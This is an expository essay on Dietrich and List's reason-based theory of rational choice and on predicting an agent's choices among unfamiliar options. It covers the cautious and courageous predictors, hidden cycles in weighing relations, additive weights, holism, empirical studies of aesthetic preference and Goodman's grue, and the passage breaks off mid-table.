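A footnote in the 2016 paper describes an even wider version. Like the courageous predictor, it requires a match in the causally relevant context properties. But beyond that, it requires only that one of the perceived bundles on offer rank at least as high as all the others, so the perceived options need not have occurred together before.

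### A fruit Bonnie has never met

Suppose the observer has seen Bonnie choose from three baskets, each with one banana and one apple. The first had a big banana and a medium apple, the second a big banana and a small apple, and the third a medium banana and a small apple. She took the banana every time, and the observer explains this by the reasons structure above. Then mangoes, which Bonnie has never encountered, become available. The table shows each predictor's predictions for four new baskets.

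| New basket | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous | Widest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mango, small apple | mango | mango | mango | mango |
| Two medium mangoes, small apple | no prediction | either mango | either mango | either mango |
| Medium mango, small chocolate-covered pear | no prediction | no prediction | mango | mango |
| Big mango, medium banana, small apple | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | mango |

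In the first basket, the full bundles are {medium} and {small}, as in the basket with the medium banana and the small apple. In the second, the mangoes are polite because there are two. No fruit in the record had that property, so the cautious predictor does not cover the basket. The semi-courageous predictor does, because Bonnie does not take politeness into account and perceives the same two bundles as before. The third basket has a new context property, "chocolate-offering". The courageous predictor does not use it because the properties salient to Bonnie never varied in the record, so no context property is causally relevant for her. The last basket contains all three sizes, which she has only seen two at a time. All the predictions in the table are correct, since Bonnie takes the largest fruit.

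The cautious predictor can make a prediction for the first basket only because being a mango is not on the list of properties. If the observer adds it because people may have views about mangoes, the cautious predictor makes no prediction for any basket containing a mango. The other predictions in the table stay the same, because the observer does not treat being a mango as salient to Bonnie.

### William's first chocolate

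Suppose the observer has watched William choose from many baskets without chocolate. He has chosen exactly as Pauline would, so the observer attributes Pauline's reasons structure to him, with politeness always salient. One of the baskets held two small apples, a big banana and a small orange, and William took an apple. The new basket is the same except that a small chocolate-covered pear replaces the orange.

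The cautious and semi-courageous predictors make no prediction, because no observed basket offered chocolate. Nothing in the record suggests that any context property affects what is salient to William, so for the courageous predictor the new basket trivially matches the old ones in its causally relevant properties. If politeness is salient, the apples are {small, polite}, the banana is {big} and the pear is {small}. These are the same bundles as in the basket with the orange, so the predicted choice is an apple, but William takes the banana. The widest version makes the same mistake.

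The two more careful predictors avoid the mistake only because "chocolate-offering" is on the list. If the observer had not thought of that property, the new basket would match the one with the orange on every listed property, and even the cautious predictor would wrongly predict an apple.

### The accuracy theorem

A predictor is accurate if it is right about every context it covers. Dietrich and List prove a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for the accuracy of each predictor:

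- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains the agent's choices in all contexts, observed and unobserved.
- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if an extension of the observer's own reasons structure explains them.
- The courageous predictor is accurate if such an extension explains them without adding any causally relevant context properties.

To prove that the cautious predictor is accurate, suppose that some reasons structure explains all the agent's choices, and that a new context K offers the same full bundles as an observed context L. Full bundles include context properties, so K and L have the same context properties and therefore the same salient properties. The agent then perceives the same set of bundles in both contexts and chooses the same ones, so the observer only has to look up which bundles the agent chose in L. This argument doesn't use the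 reasons structure that the observer attributed to the agent, so the cautious predictor can be accurate even if the observer is wrong about what the agent cares about.

The semi-courageous predictor lacks this protection. Suppose Bonnie is allergic to mangoes and will take any other fruit instead. Being a mango is salient to her, but the observer has left this property out because no observed basket contained a mango. A reasons structure explains all her choices, but it does not extend the observer's, in which only the three sizes are salient in every basket without chocolate. The semi-courageous predictor then wrongly predicts that she will take a mango from the second basket in the table.

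William's case meets the semi-courageous condition. His true reasons structure differs from the observer's only in baskets with chocolate, so it extends the observer's structure. But it also adds a causally relevant property, which the condition for the courageous predictor rules out. In a similar example from Dietrich and List, an observer cannot tell from a record without luxury goods whether their presence would change what motivates the agent.

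### How much the theorem establishes

The semi-courageous and courageous predictors rely mainly on the assumption that the reasons structure persists. If it does, the agent will perceive the new options and rank the perceived bundles as the observer expects, and it follows almost immediately that the prediction is correct. The theorem provides no evidence that the assumption is true.

The prediction for two mangoes and an apple is reliable only if Bonnie doesn't care about anything new in the mangoes. The prediction for the mango and the chocolate-covered pear also requires that chocolate not change what she cares about. The courageous condition would guarantee the widest predictions too, because an observer who has the salient properties and the weighing relation right will identify the top-ranked bundle. But these predictions rely more heavily on the weighing relation, which may include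 comparisons that no past choice has tested.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If William's first chocolate basket contains two big bananas, a small apple and a small chocolate-covered pear, he will take a banana whether or not politeness is salient to him. An observer who knows nothing about his weakness for chocolate will still predict this correctly.

The observer can test part of the assumption against the agent's recorded choices. These choices reveal bundle A to be at least as good as bundle B if, in some context, the agent chose an option with full bundle A when one with full bundle B was on offer. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices fit some reasons structure if and only if the agent always chooses any available option whose full bundle is revealed to be at least as good as that of every option on offer. For example, suppose a guest takes only the medium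 apple when the alternative is a small banana, and the next day takes only the small apple when the alternative is a medium banana. No reasons structure with the five listed properties fits both choices.

Passing this test means little if the record is short, because a few choices are easy to fit. Dietrich and List say that a large and representative record, such as a sizeable random sample of all the contexts, may be good evidence that the pattern will continue. Such a record helps when the unobserved contexts are like the observed ones and the observer happened to miss them, but it helps less with options that are new to the world. If mangoes have only just reached the market, even a very long record contains only baskets without mangoes.

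The evidence then has to come from somewhere other than past choices. Dietrich and List argue that an explanation that fits past choices by coincidence is more likely to fail in new contexts than one that correctly describes the agent's psychology. They accept verbal reports and neurophysiological data as evidence about what is salient. The observer could ask Bonnie whether she has anything against mangoes. But Dietrich and List suggest that people may know more about what they care about in a given context than about which circumstances make them care about it. William may sincerely report that he cares about politeness without knowing that the smell of chocolate will make him forget it, so asking him would do little to prevent the courageous predictor's mistake.

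### Forecasts and rules

A correct forecast of what an agent will choose does not show that the agent should choose it. An observer who has often seen William near chocolate can predict that he will take the big banana, but this gives William no reason to take it. The courageous predictor extended William's old reasons structure to the new basket and wrongly forecast that he would take an apple. If William regards his behaviour around chocolate as a lapse, though, an apple may be what he would want a friend to recommend, so extending the old structure could still give good advice.

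In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List distinguish normative reasons, which ought to affect an agent's preferences, from motivating reasons, which actually do. The danger to people is a normative reason against reckless driving, even for a driver it does not motivate. The "ought" may be moral or may concern only what would be rational for the agent.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, apply the 2016 framework to moral theories. On their account, a moral theory specifies what matters through a normative relevance function N, which replaces the salience function and assigns to each context the properties that matter there. It specifies how those properties matter through a weighing relation, which determines which bundles of them outweigh which others. An option is permissible in a context if its bundle of relevant properties outweighs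 or ties with the bundle of every available option. The theory thus determines which options the agent may choose, whatever the agent actually does.

One of their examples is satisficing utilitarianism, which permits an option if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. This property is relational, so adding an option can change whether the others are permissible. If the available options have total welfare of 85 and 100, both are permissible. Adding an option with a total of 120 raises the threshold to 96, so the option with 85 is no longer permissible. The theory covers the new option without any record of past choices, because it already specifies which of the option's properties matter.

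Persistence therefore means something different for a normative theory than for a prediction. If William takes the banana, an observer who predicted that he would take an apple has to revise the reasons structure. A theory on which politeness always matters needs no revision, because William has violated it. Dietrich and List call a theory universalist if the same properties matter in every context, and relativist if they vary, for example with social conventions. A relativist theory must specify which features of a context should change what matters. Specifying them is the normative counterpart of identifying which context properties are causally relevant.

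A rule must also handle cases in which an observer can decline to make a prediction. If a theory neither ranks one of two options' bundles above the other nor ranks them equally, neither option is permissible by the standard given above, and the agent faces a moral dilemma. Dietrich and List also consider a weaker standard, which permits both options because it permits any option whose bundle is not strictly outweighed by that of another available option. An observer cannot tell which standard is right from a record of what agents did in such cases.

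A forecast has authority for the agent only if someone shows that the properties that will motivate the agent ought to count, and that the agent's way of weighing them is acceptable. It must also be true that nothing else about the new option matters. If a shopper will ignore sustainable farming, that is reason enough for a forecaster to leave it out of the shopper's reasons structure, but not for an adviser to do so.

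It is also not enough for the forecast to agree with an acceptable rule in one case. From two big mangoes and a small apple, Bonnie and Pauline both take a mango. Dietrich and List call Bonnie's choice justifiable because politeness and size, weighed as Pauline weighs them, would support it, even though politeness did not motivate her. But this does not justify using Bonnie's reasons structure as a guide to politeness in other baskets, because from one big mango and two small apples, Bonnie takes the mango while Pauline takes an apple.

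The agent can sometimes supply what is missing by reflecting on which considerations deserve attention. If Bonnie is alone with the basket, she may conclude that only size matters and that she has no objection to mangoes. The prediction that she will take the largest mango is then also sound advice. William may conclude that politeness should count even when the basket contains chocolate. If he acts on this, the prediction based on his past behaviour around chocolate will be wrong.

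## New combinations of familiar properties

Bonnie had only seen two sizes of fruit at a time, but her ranking of the sizes was enough to predict her choice from a basket with all three. The prediction worked because she ranks big above medium and both above small, so her ranking has no cycle. Some agents rank property bundles in a cycle even though their preferences in every motivational state are complete and transitive, and the cycle can stay hidden until a new option arrives.

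### Three cars and a hidden cycle

Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars. The Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and green (environmentally friendly), and the Family Hybrid is big and green. Any set of these three properties can be salient to the buyer. The table gives the buyer's preferences when at least two of the properties are salient.

| Salient properties | Hummer | Beetle | Hybrid | Preferences |
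|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, big, green | {fast, big} | {fast, green} | {big, green} | all three tie |
| fast, big | {fast, big} | {fast} | {big} | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid |
| big, green | {big} | {green} | {big, green} | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle |
| fast, green | {fast} | {fast, green} | {green} | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer |

When only one property is salient, the buyer prefers the two cars that have it to the one that lacks it. When none is salient, all three cars tie.

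These preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2, so some weighing relation generates them. But the second row requires {fast} > {big}, the third requires {big} > {green}, and the fourth requires {green} > {fast}. Any weighing relation that generates the buyer's preferences must contain this cycle. The cycle doesn't show up in the preferences because each comparison arises in a different motivational state.

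Suppose dealers introduce a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, and an Eco-Prius that is only green. When all three properties are salient, the buyer's weighing relation ranks the Ferrari above the van, the van above the Prius, and the Prius above the Ferrari. It ranks every pair of new cars, but the ranking is cyclic, so it is not a preference order and none of the three cars is a best choice.

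To form a preference order over the new cars, the buyer must either change her preference between two old ones or violate an axiom. Suppose she settles on Ferrari ≻ van ≻ Prius. Neither the Ferrari nor the Prius is big, so by Axiom 2 she also prefers the Ferrari to the Prius when only speed and greenness are salient. In that state the Ferrari ties with the Hummer, since both are fast and neither is green, and the Prius ties with the Hybrid. She must therefore prefer the Hummer to the Hybrid, but the last row of the table has the opposite preference.

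The cycle can also appear without any new cars if the cars on offer affect which properties are salient. Dietrich and List suppose that, when the buyer compares two cars, only the properties that distinguish them are salient. The Beetle and the Hybrid are both green, so she compares them on speed and size and takes the Beetle. The Hybrid and the Hummer are both big, and she takes the Hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle are both fast, and she takes the Hummer. An observer who sees these three choices can expect a cycle among the one-property cars when they become available.

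### Weak independence

Dietrich and List trace the cycle to the missing cars. They call a set P of properties weakly independent if, whenever some option has all the properties in a bundle, some option has those properties and no others in P. The three original cars violate this condition. For example, the Hummer is fast, but no car is fast without being big or green.

They assume that P is weakly independent and that, for any two possible motivational states, some possible state includes both. Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent's preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a complete and transitive weighing relation generates them.

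The reasoning is simplest when all the properties in P can be salient at once. In that state, every possible bundle belongs to some option, so the agent's preference order over options yields a complete and transitive order of bundles. The same order generates the agent's preferences in every other state M. Suppose x and y have the bundles A and B in M. By weak independence, there are options x′ and y′ whose only properties in P are those in A and B, respectively. By Axiom 1, x ties with x′ in M, and y ties with y′. If the rest of P then becomes salient, the agent's preference between x′ and y′ stays the same by Axiom 2, because neither has any of the newly salient properties.

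Dietrich and List say that an agent who can compare one option for each bundle has an "Olympian perspective". The buyer would have this perspective if the market had always included the Ferrari, the van, the Prius and an East German Trabant, which has none of the three properties. In that case, her weighing relation could not have been cyclic.

The theorem rules out cycles only if the relevant options are already in X, so it gives limited reassurance about new ones. If X contains just the cars on the market, weak independence means that every one-property car is already on sale. A car that is fast, big and green would still be new, and the theorem does not cover it. X could instead include every car the buyer can imagine. If she has a preference order over all of these, her weighing relation is transitive, but an observer who has only seen her choose among real cars may be unable to work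 out what that relation is.

Transitivity can still help the observer. Suppose another buyer is indifferent between {fast, big} and {big, green}, and ranks {fast, big} above {fast}. If her weighing relation is transitive, she must also rank {big, green} above {fast}. The observer can then predict that she will prefer the Hybrid to a Ferrari, even though she has never compared their bundles.

### What separability settles

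A separable weighing relation settles many more comparisons. Under such a relation, adding the same properties to two bundles never changes their ranking. Separability would also have ruled out the hidden cycle. If {fast} ranks above {big}, then {fast, green} must rank above {big, green}, so the Beetle ranks above the Hybrid when all three properties are salient. Separability likewise puts the Hummer above the Beetle and the Hybrid above the Hummer. The three old cars would then form a cycle, which is impossible if the buyer has a preference order over them.

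Suppose a buyer likes all three properties and ranks {fast} above {big} and {big} above {green}. Three properties form eight bundles, which make 28 pairs. If her weighing relation is complete, transitive and separable, these preferences determine how she ranks the bundles in all but one pair. {fast, big, green}, {fast, big} and {fast, green} rank highest, in that order, and {big}, {green} and the empty bundle rank lowest, in that order. {fast} and {big, green} fall in between, where either could rank higher or they could tie. Her ranking of single properties therefore does not determine whether she prefers the Ferrari to the Hybrid.

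Additive weights would settle this. Each property gets a numerical weight, negative if it counts against an option, and the agent ranks bundles by the sum of their weights. Weights of 5 for fast, 3 for big and 1 for green put the Ferrari ahead of the Hybrid by 5 to 4, while weights of 4, 3 and 2 put the Hybrid ahead by 5 to 4. Both sets of weights agree on the other 27 comparisons.

A lexicographic rule needs no weights. The house-buyer, for example, looks at quality only if two houses cost the same. A car buyer who follows such a rule and puts speed first prefers the Ferrari, just as she would with weights of 4, 2 and 1. But under this rule, no amount of size and greenness can make up for a lack of speed.

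Additivity simplifies a ranking more as the number of properties grows. Ten yes-or-no properties can form 1,024 bundles, and so 523,776 pairs. Separability lets an observer ignore whatever two bundles share, which reduces these pairs to 29,524 distinct comparisons. An additive ranking requires only ten weights.

### Separable rankings without additive weights

A separable ranking does not always have additive weights. The statistician Bruno de Finetti raised a similar question in probability theory, asking whether a well-behaved ranking of events by likelihood always matches some assignment of numerical probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg (1959), in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets*, proved that it does when there are up to four basic possibilities but that it can fail when there are five. Their result also applies to bundles of properties.

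For an example of their kind, take a buyer choosing extras for a car. She begins with weights of 1 for an alarm, 2 for a radio, 5 for a tow bar, 6 for a sunroof and 10 for heated seats. These weights produce four ties between bundles with no extras in common, and she breaks them as follows:

- alarm and tow bar above sunroof (6 each);
- alarm and sunroof above radio and tow bar (7 each);
- tow bar and sunroof above alarm and heated seats (11 each);
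- radio and heated seats above alarm, tow bar and sunroof (12 each).

If two tied bundles share some extras, she ignores them and breaks the tie the same way. She ranks all other bundles by their weights. Her ranking is complete and separable, and it is transitive because no three bundles tie.

But no additive weights generate this ranking. Across the four comparisons, each extra appears equally often in the higher-ranked bundles and in the lower-ranked ones. The alarm, for example, appears twice in each group. The two groups therefore have the same total weight, whatever the weights are. To generate the ranking, each higher-ranked bundle would have to weigh more than the one it beats, which would make the totals unequal.

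Dana Scott (1964), in *Measurement Structures and Linear Inequalities*, proved that a complete ranking of all the bundles has additive weights if it has no balanced list of this kind. In the example, the original weights correctly rank every pair that they do not leave tied, so an observer could use them to predict all of the buyer's choices except the few between tied bundles.

### Multi-attribute utility theory

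In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a practical method for valuing options that differ in several attributes. Dietrich and List cite the book as related work that does not describe attributes as reasons. Analysts applied the method to plans for Mexico City's airports, which they compared on six attributes, including cost, travel time and noise. Nobody had experience of the planned airports, so the analysts had to work out the value of each plan from its attributes.

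Before adding anything up, an analyst questions the decision-maker to test whether certain independence conditions hold. A group of attributes is preferentially independent if the ranking of options that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the other attributes. This condition is the counterpart of separability. If every group is preferentially independent, and there are at least three attributes that matter and vary continuously, the ranking has an additive representation. The result does not apply to the car extras because they do not vary continuously, so the analyst cannot ask how much more of one extra would make up for slightly less of another.

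Other conditions, such as additive independence, concern gambles. Under additive independence, the decision-maker cares only about the chance of each attribute, not about which attributes occur together. For example, one box is equally likely to contain the date cake, which is sweet and healthy, or the potato cake, which is neither. Another is equally likely to contain the oat cake, which is only healthy, or the chocolate cake, which is only sweet. Both boxes give an even chance of sweetness and of health, so under additive independence they are equally good.

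The agent whose weighing function assigned 10 to {sweet, healthy}, 6 to {healthy}, 3 to {sweet} and 0 to the empty bundle fails this test. It values the first box at 5 and the second at 4.5, because sweetness adds 3 to an unhealthy cake but 4 to a healthy one. Adding weights of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness would still give the same ranking of the four cakes, so the interaction shows up only when the agent chooses between gambles.

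Keeney and Raiffa also give a formula that allows such interactions. It requires utility independence, which means that the ranking of gambles over any group of attributes does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For yes-or-no properties, the value W(A) of a bundle A then satisfies

1 + cW(A) = the product of (1 + cw) over the properties in A,

where w is the value of each property by itself and c is a constant that measures interaction. In the cake example c is 1/18. If freshness alone is worth 4, the formula values a sweet, healthy and fresh cake at about 16.2, while adding the three separate values gives 13. With ten properties, the formula needs ten separate values and one constant. It is still restrictive, because it cannot represent the drinker who likes coldness in white wine but not in red.

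If additivity does hold, gambles over old options can determine how a new option ranks. Suppose the buyer who may have weights of 5, 3 and 1 or of 4, 3 and 2 finds only speed and size salient, and an analyst offers her a choice between a Beetle and a gamble that yields either a Hummer or a Hybrid. With the first set of weights, she is indifferent when the chance of a Hummer is 40%. With the second, she is indifferent at 25%. The analyst can infer that the weight on size is 0.6 times the weight on speed in the first case and 0.75 times in the second.

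A similar gamble when only speed and greenness are salient shows that greenness is worth either 0.2 or 0.5 times as much as speed. Size and greenness together are therefore worth either 0.8 or 1.25 times as much as speed. She will prefer the Ferrari to the Hybrid if the figure is 0.8, and the Hybrid if it is 1.25. The analyst can work this out without mentioning a Ferrari, but only by assuming that size and greenness do not interact.

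### The case against adding

Philosophers have long doubted that value is additive. Their basic argument is that if it were, a property would make the same difference to the value of every bundle it joins, but the difference some properties make varies from bundle to bundle. The cases offered as evidence of this variation differ in how strongly they count against additivity.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, and so does mere awareness, but awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable.

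Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, criticized the common method of testing whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels had used this method in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), where one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kagan replied that this inference assumes a factor that makes a difference in one case must make a difference in every case. Killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker die, even if killing is worse than letting die in other cases.

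Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration favouring an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may no longer be one if you learn that they stole it from a library. Dietrich and List point out that a reason can unambiguously count "in favour of" or "against" the options it applies to only under separability.

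Moore's example shows that the size of a property's contribution varies. This rules out additive values, but it need not affect the ranking of sure options. The agent with the four cakes has non-additive values and still ranks the cakes as if by adding. So the first premise is true of values but too strong for rankings. Kagan's and Dancy's examples also threaten separability. In Kagan's, a difference that matters in one setting disappears in another, and holism also allows the difference to reverse.

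A defender of additivity can reply that the list of properties is incomplete. Dietrich and List allow the list to include combinations of other properties, so "cold and white" can have its own weight. With enough combined properties, any set of values becomes additive. For example, the values of the four cakes are additive if sweetness has a weight of 3, health a weight of 6, and being both sweet and healthy a weight of 1. Moore similarly calculated the value of a whole by adding its parts' values to a further value that belongs to the whole as such.

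This reply saves additivity but makes it useless for predicting how an agent will rank a new combination. Ten properties would need up to 1,023 weights, one for each non-empty bundle. The diner who likes smoked salmon and ice cream knows the weight of each but has no weight yet for having them together. Setting that weight to zero assumes that the flavours do not interact, which is what the diner doubts.

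Roger Crisp offers a different defence in *Particularizing Particularism* (2000), arguing that the reasons that vary are not ultimate. In the library case, the ultimate reason might be to respect people's property. This always favours returning a book to its owner, but here the owner is the library. The same reply may work for wine. Cold makes the tannins in a red wine taste harsher, so someone who always dislikes harshness can like cold in one wine and dislike it in another. Cold and tannins then interact in the chemistry and perception of wine, and the drinker's values can still be additive.

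On this view, predicting how someone will rank a new combination requires finding out which ultimate properties it has and then applying the weights. A diner who is good at imagining flavours may be able to work out those properties for smoked-salmon ice cream, but an observer who knows only that the diner likes salmon and ice cream cannot.

The ethical arguments concern what is valuable or what people ought to do. Dietrich and List note that the dispute over holism is usually about normative reasons, though it has a counterpart for motivating reasons. People might weigh properties additively even if value is not additive, and whether they do is an empirical question.

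### How people value unfamiliar combinations

Paintings are a hard test because they have no obvious list of properties. In *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration...*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate impressionist, cubist, abstract and other paintings on a four-point scale. Seven people in a laboratory each rated 1,001 paintings, and 1,359 people online each rated about 60.

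The researchers described each painting by 13 features. Software measured nine of them, such as contrast and the size of the largest segment of the image. Thirteen people with experience of art judged the other four: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotional tone. The model predicted a person's rating by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results.

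For all seven laboratory participants, the model's predictions for paintings not used to fit it correlated with the actual ratings more strongly than chance would explain. Weights fitted to other laboratory participants, or to the online group, also predicted each laboratory participant's ratings better than chance. The model predicted differences in liking within each genre too, so its success was not due only to people preferring some genres to others.

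People still differed in their weights. When Iigaya and colleagues fitted the model to each online participant separately, they found three clusters. The largest, with 78% of participants, tended to prefer concrete images, such as scenery and impressionist works. Another 15% preferred abstract art and fields of colour, and 7% strongly preferred dynamic images such as cubist paintings. John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, said in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that capturing the more individual part of taste would require studying each person more closely, and that the results might not generalize to others.

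In a further test, 382 new participants rated 716 photographs of subjects such as landscapes, animals and food. Using only features that software can measure, a model fitted to photographs predicted ratings of paintings better than chance, and a model fitted to paintings did the same for photographs, though less accurately. In these tests both the people and the pictures were new to the model.

These results show that a fixed set of weights can predict some of people's liking for new combinations of visual features. They do not rule out interactions between features, because a prediction can be better than chance and still miss much of what makes someone like a painting. The software also calculated some features in non-additive ways, for example by first dividing the image into segments, so these features may already reflect interactions before the model adds them up.

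One way to look for missed interactions is to compare the model with one that can combine features more freely. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, did this with six people who each rated 1,000 paintings in a brain scanner over four days. The weighted sum again predicted each person's ratings. A neural network adapted from object recognition, which did not have to add up a list of features, was about as accurate. This is some evidence that the sum missed little that the network could detect, though the researchers note that the network might have improved with more training.

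Films provide a similar test with constantly changing images. In *Visual features predict continuous aesthetic preferences in naturalistic and artistic movies*, viewers used a slider to rate how appealing they found two films from moment to moment. *Home* shows natural scenery, and *Loving Vincent* is an animation in the style of Van Gogh. Linear models based on features such as colour, symmetry and motion predicted ratings for parts of the films not used to fit them. According to *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, models also generalized from one film to the other and from one viewer to another, but predictions across viewers were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*.

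None of these experiments separates adding from averaging. Bennett, Radulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Affect-congruent attention modulates generalized reward expectations*, came closer by teaching 120 people the value of six symbols. Two symbols produced a reward 25% of the time, two 50% and two 75%. Participants learned these values well, choosing the better of two symbols 89% of the time. They then had to value compounds of two symbols they had never seen together, without finding out whether their choices were rewarded.

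Participants chose the compound with the higher average value 71% of the time, which fits both adding and averaging. Choices between a compound and a single symbol were more informative. Participants chose the single symbol 61% of the time, whereas adding the probabilities would make a 25% symbol and a 50% symbol together worth more than a single 50% symbol. Bennett and colleagues take such choices to support a weighted average.

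The difference matters because averaging is not separable. Adding a 50% symbol to a 25% one raises the average to 37.5%, but adding it to a 75% one lowers the average to 62.5%. Whether a symbol makes a compound better or worse depends on what else is in the compound, much as holists would expect.

However, the choices do not rule out every additive rule. If people treat 50% as neutral and give the 25%, 50% and 75% symbols weights of −25, 0 and +25, adding a 25% symbol to a 50% one makes the compound worse than the 50% symbol alone, as participants seemed to think. A choice between a single 75% symbol and a compound of a 75% and a 50% symbol would distinguish this rule from averaging, because averaging favours the single symbol while these weights produce a tie. Participants did not face this choice in this part of the experiment, where all the single symbols were 50% ones.

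Mood also affected how participants combined the symbols. Before each block of choices, they watched a 90-second film clip that was happy, neutral or sad, depending on their group. In one test, they chose between a compound of a 25% and a 75% symbol and a compound of two 50% symbols, which had the same average. The happy group chose the mixed compound most often and the sad group least often, though the effect weakened in later blocks. Eye-tracking and computational modelling suggested that happy participants paid more attention to the better symbol and sad participants to the worse one. In Dietrich and List's model a property is either salient or not, but here attention seems to have varied by degrees. An observer who knew exactly what each symbol was worth to a participant, but not the participant's mood, could still have mispredicted their choice.

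The weights placed on a food's properties can be stable across occasions. *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources of economic values in monkeys* reports that the values monkeys placed on fat and sugar predicted their choices across sessions and flavours. Each monkey had its own trade-off between nutrients and the amount of food, and one monkey's values predicted another's choices only when the two had similar trade-offs.

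The symbols in Bennett and colleagues' experiment had no meanings that could clash, and most paintings combine features in ways familiar from earlier paintings. Interactions are more likely when a familiar property appears in an unfamiliar kind of thing. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that a visual feature's effect on preference depends on the item's category. It also cites experiments in which people shown plain patches of colour preferred cool colours such as blue to warm ones such as red. Someone who used the weight for blue from those patches to rank steaks would probably get the ranking wrong.

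## Which property the agent cares about

A prediction about a new option can also be wrong because the observer is mistaken about which property the agent cares about. Past choices may not reveal this mistake, since the right property and the wrong one can both fit all of them.

### Sets of options and tests

How a property applies to a new option depends on what a property is. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List distinguish two approaches. On the extensional approach, a property is the set of options that have it. On the intensional approach, a description such as "being red" defines the property, which picks out a set of options without being identical to it.

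Suppose X contains only four election candidates, Ana, Boris, Carla and Dev, of whom only Ana and Boris are at least 50 years old. On the extensional approach, the property of being at least 50 is the set {Ana, Boris}. Then Ruth, who is 60, enters the race. She isn't in the set, so on a literal reading she lacks the property. She also lacks every other property that consists of the original candidates. She would therefore have an empty bundle in every motivational state, as would any other newcomer. By Axiom 1, the voter would be indifferent between all newcomers, whatever they were like.

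Nothing in the set {Ana, Boris} determines whether Ruth should be added to it. With ten new candidates, there are 1,024 ways to choose which of them to add. The meaning of "at least 50 years old" does determine whether Ruth belongs, because it sets a condition that she either meets or doesn't.

In their *Noûs* paper, Dietrich and List use the extensional definition but note that their results also hold if properties are sentences. A defender of the extensional definition could let X contain every possible candidate, so that the set of those aged 50 or over already includes Ruth. But nobody can list such a set, and an observer would still need the test to find out whether she is in it.

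Some descriptions, such as Dietrich and List's example of "80% fat-free" and "20% fat", apply to the same options in every possible case, so no new yoghurt can have one property without the other. The problem arises when two properties have coincided so far but a new option could have one without the other.

### One record, several properties

Suppose that Ana and Boris are also the only candidates with at least 25 years of political experience. A voter has always preferred either of them to Carla or Dev, and is indifferent between Ana and Boris and between Carla and Dev. Ruth has been in politics for a year. Another new candidate, Sam, is 47 and has been in politics for more than 25 years. The table shows four hypotheses about the voter that all fit the old preferences.

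| What the voter cares about | Old candidates | Ruth or Sam? |
|---|---|---|
| Age of 50 or over, as a merit | Ana and Boris above Carla and Dev | Ruth |
| 25 years' experience, as a merit | the same | Sam |
| Both, as merits | the same | not determined |
| Experience as a merit, age as a smaller drawback | the same | Sam |

On the third hypothesis, the weighing relation ranks the bundle of both properties above the empty bundle, but the record contains no comparison of age alone with experience alone. Assuming additive weights would not settle that comparison, because the record requires only that the two weights have a positive sum. The weights could be 3 for experience and −1 for age, in which case the voter would rank Ruth below even Carla and Dev, who are young and inexperienced.

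Any number of further elections with the same kinds of candidate would add no information. A vote between Ruth and Sam would refute at least one hypothesis, but the observer wants a forecast before it happens.

### Grue mugs

Age and experience both have clear tests, so defining properties by their meaning does not tell the observer which one the agent cares about. Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even a property as simple as green has rivals with equally clear tests. His example, "grue", can be adapted to a shopper who always buys green mugs. A mug is grue if it went on sale before 2030 and is green, or if it went on sale in 2030 or later and is blue.

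Every green mug that goes on sale before 2030 is grue, and no other mug from that period is. A record of choices that ends before 2030 therefore fits a liking for grue just as well as a liking for green. But if the shopper is offered a new green mug and a new blue one from 2030 on, they will choose the green mug if they like green and the blue one if they like grue. Changing the date in the definition produces more properties like grue, and no record can rule out a liking for those whose date is still to come.

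Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition is no reason to dismiss it, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Call a mug bleen if it went on sale before 2030 and is blue, or went on sale later and is green. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define green, because a mug is green if it went on sale before 2030 and is grue, or went on sale later and is bleen.

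Goodman called predicates projectible if they support inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. He thought "green" is projectible largely because people have often used it in such inferences, while they have never used "grue". David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), appealed instead to natural properties, which make the things that share them objectively similar. He applied this to desires as well as beliefs. He thought an interpreter should presume that people want long lives, and not that people born on Mondays want to live for an even number of weeks.

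This presumption is enough to set grue aside, but it doesn't settle the choice between Ruth and Sam, because people routinely project both age and experience. It can also mislead, since a wine drinker may insist on Champagne, which must come from inside a legal boundary, and a collector may want only stamps issued before 1900. An observer needs to know which classification the agent uses, and naturalness is only a clue to that. The collector checks the date of every stamp, and a shopper who wanted grue mugs would have to find out when each mug went on sale.

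### Two explanations of Coco

Observers can also disagree about whether an agent's concerns change with the context. Coco, another guest at Dietrich and List's dinner party, is indifferent between all the fruit in the basket unless some of it is chocolate-covered. Then the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit. The table gives two reasons structures that fit his choices.

| | Changing concerns | Constant concerns |
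|---|---|---|
| Salient without chocolate | nothing | big, medium, small, chocolate-offering |
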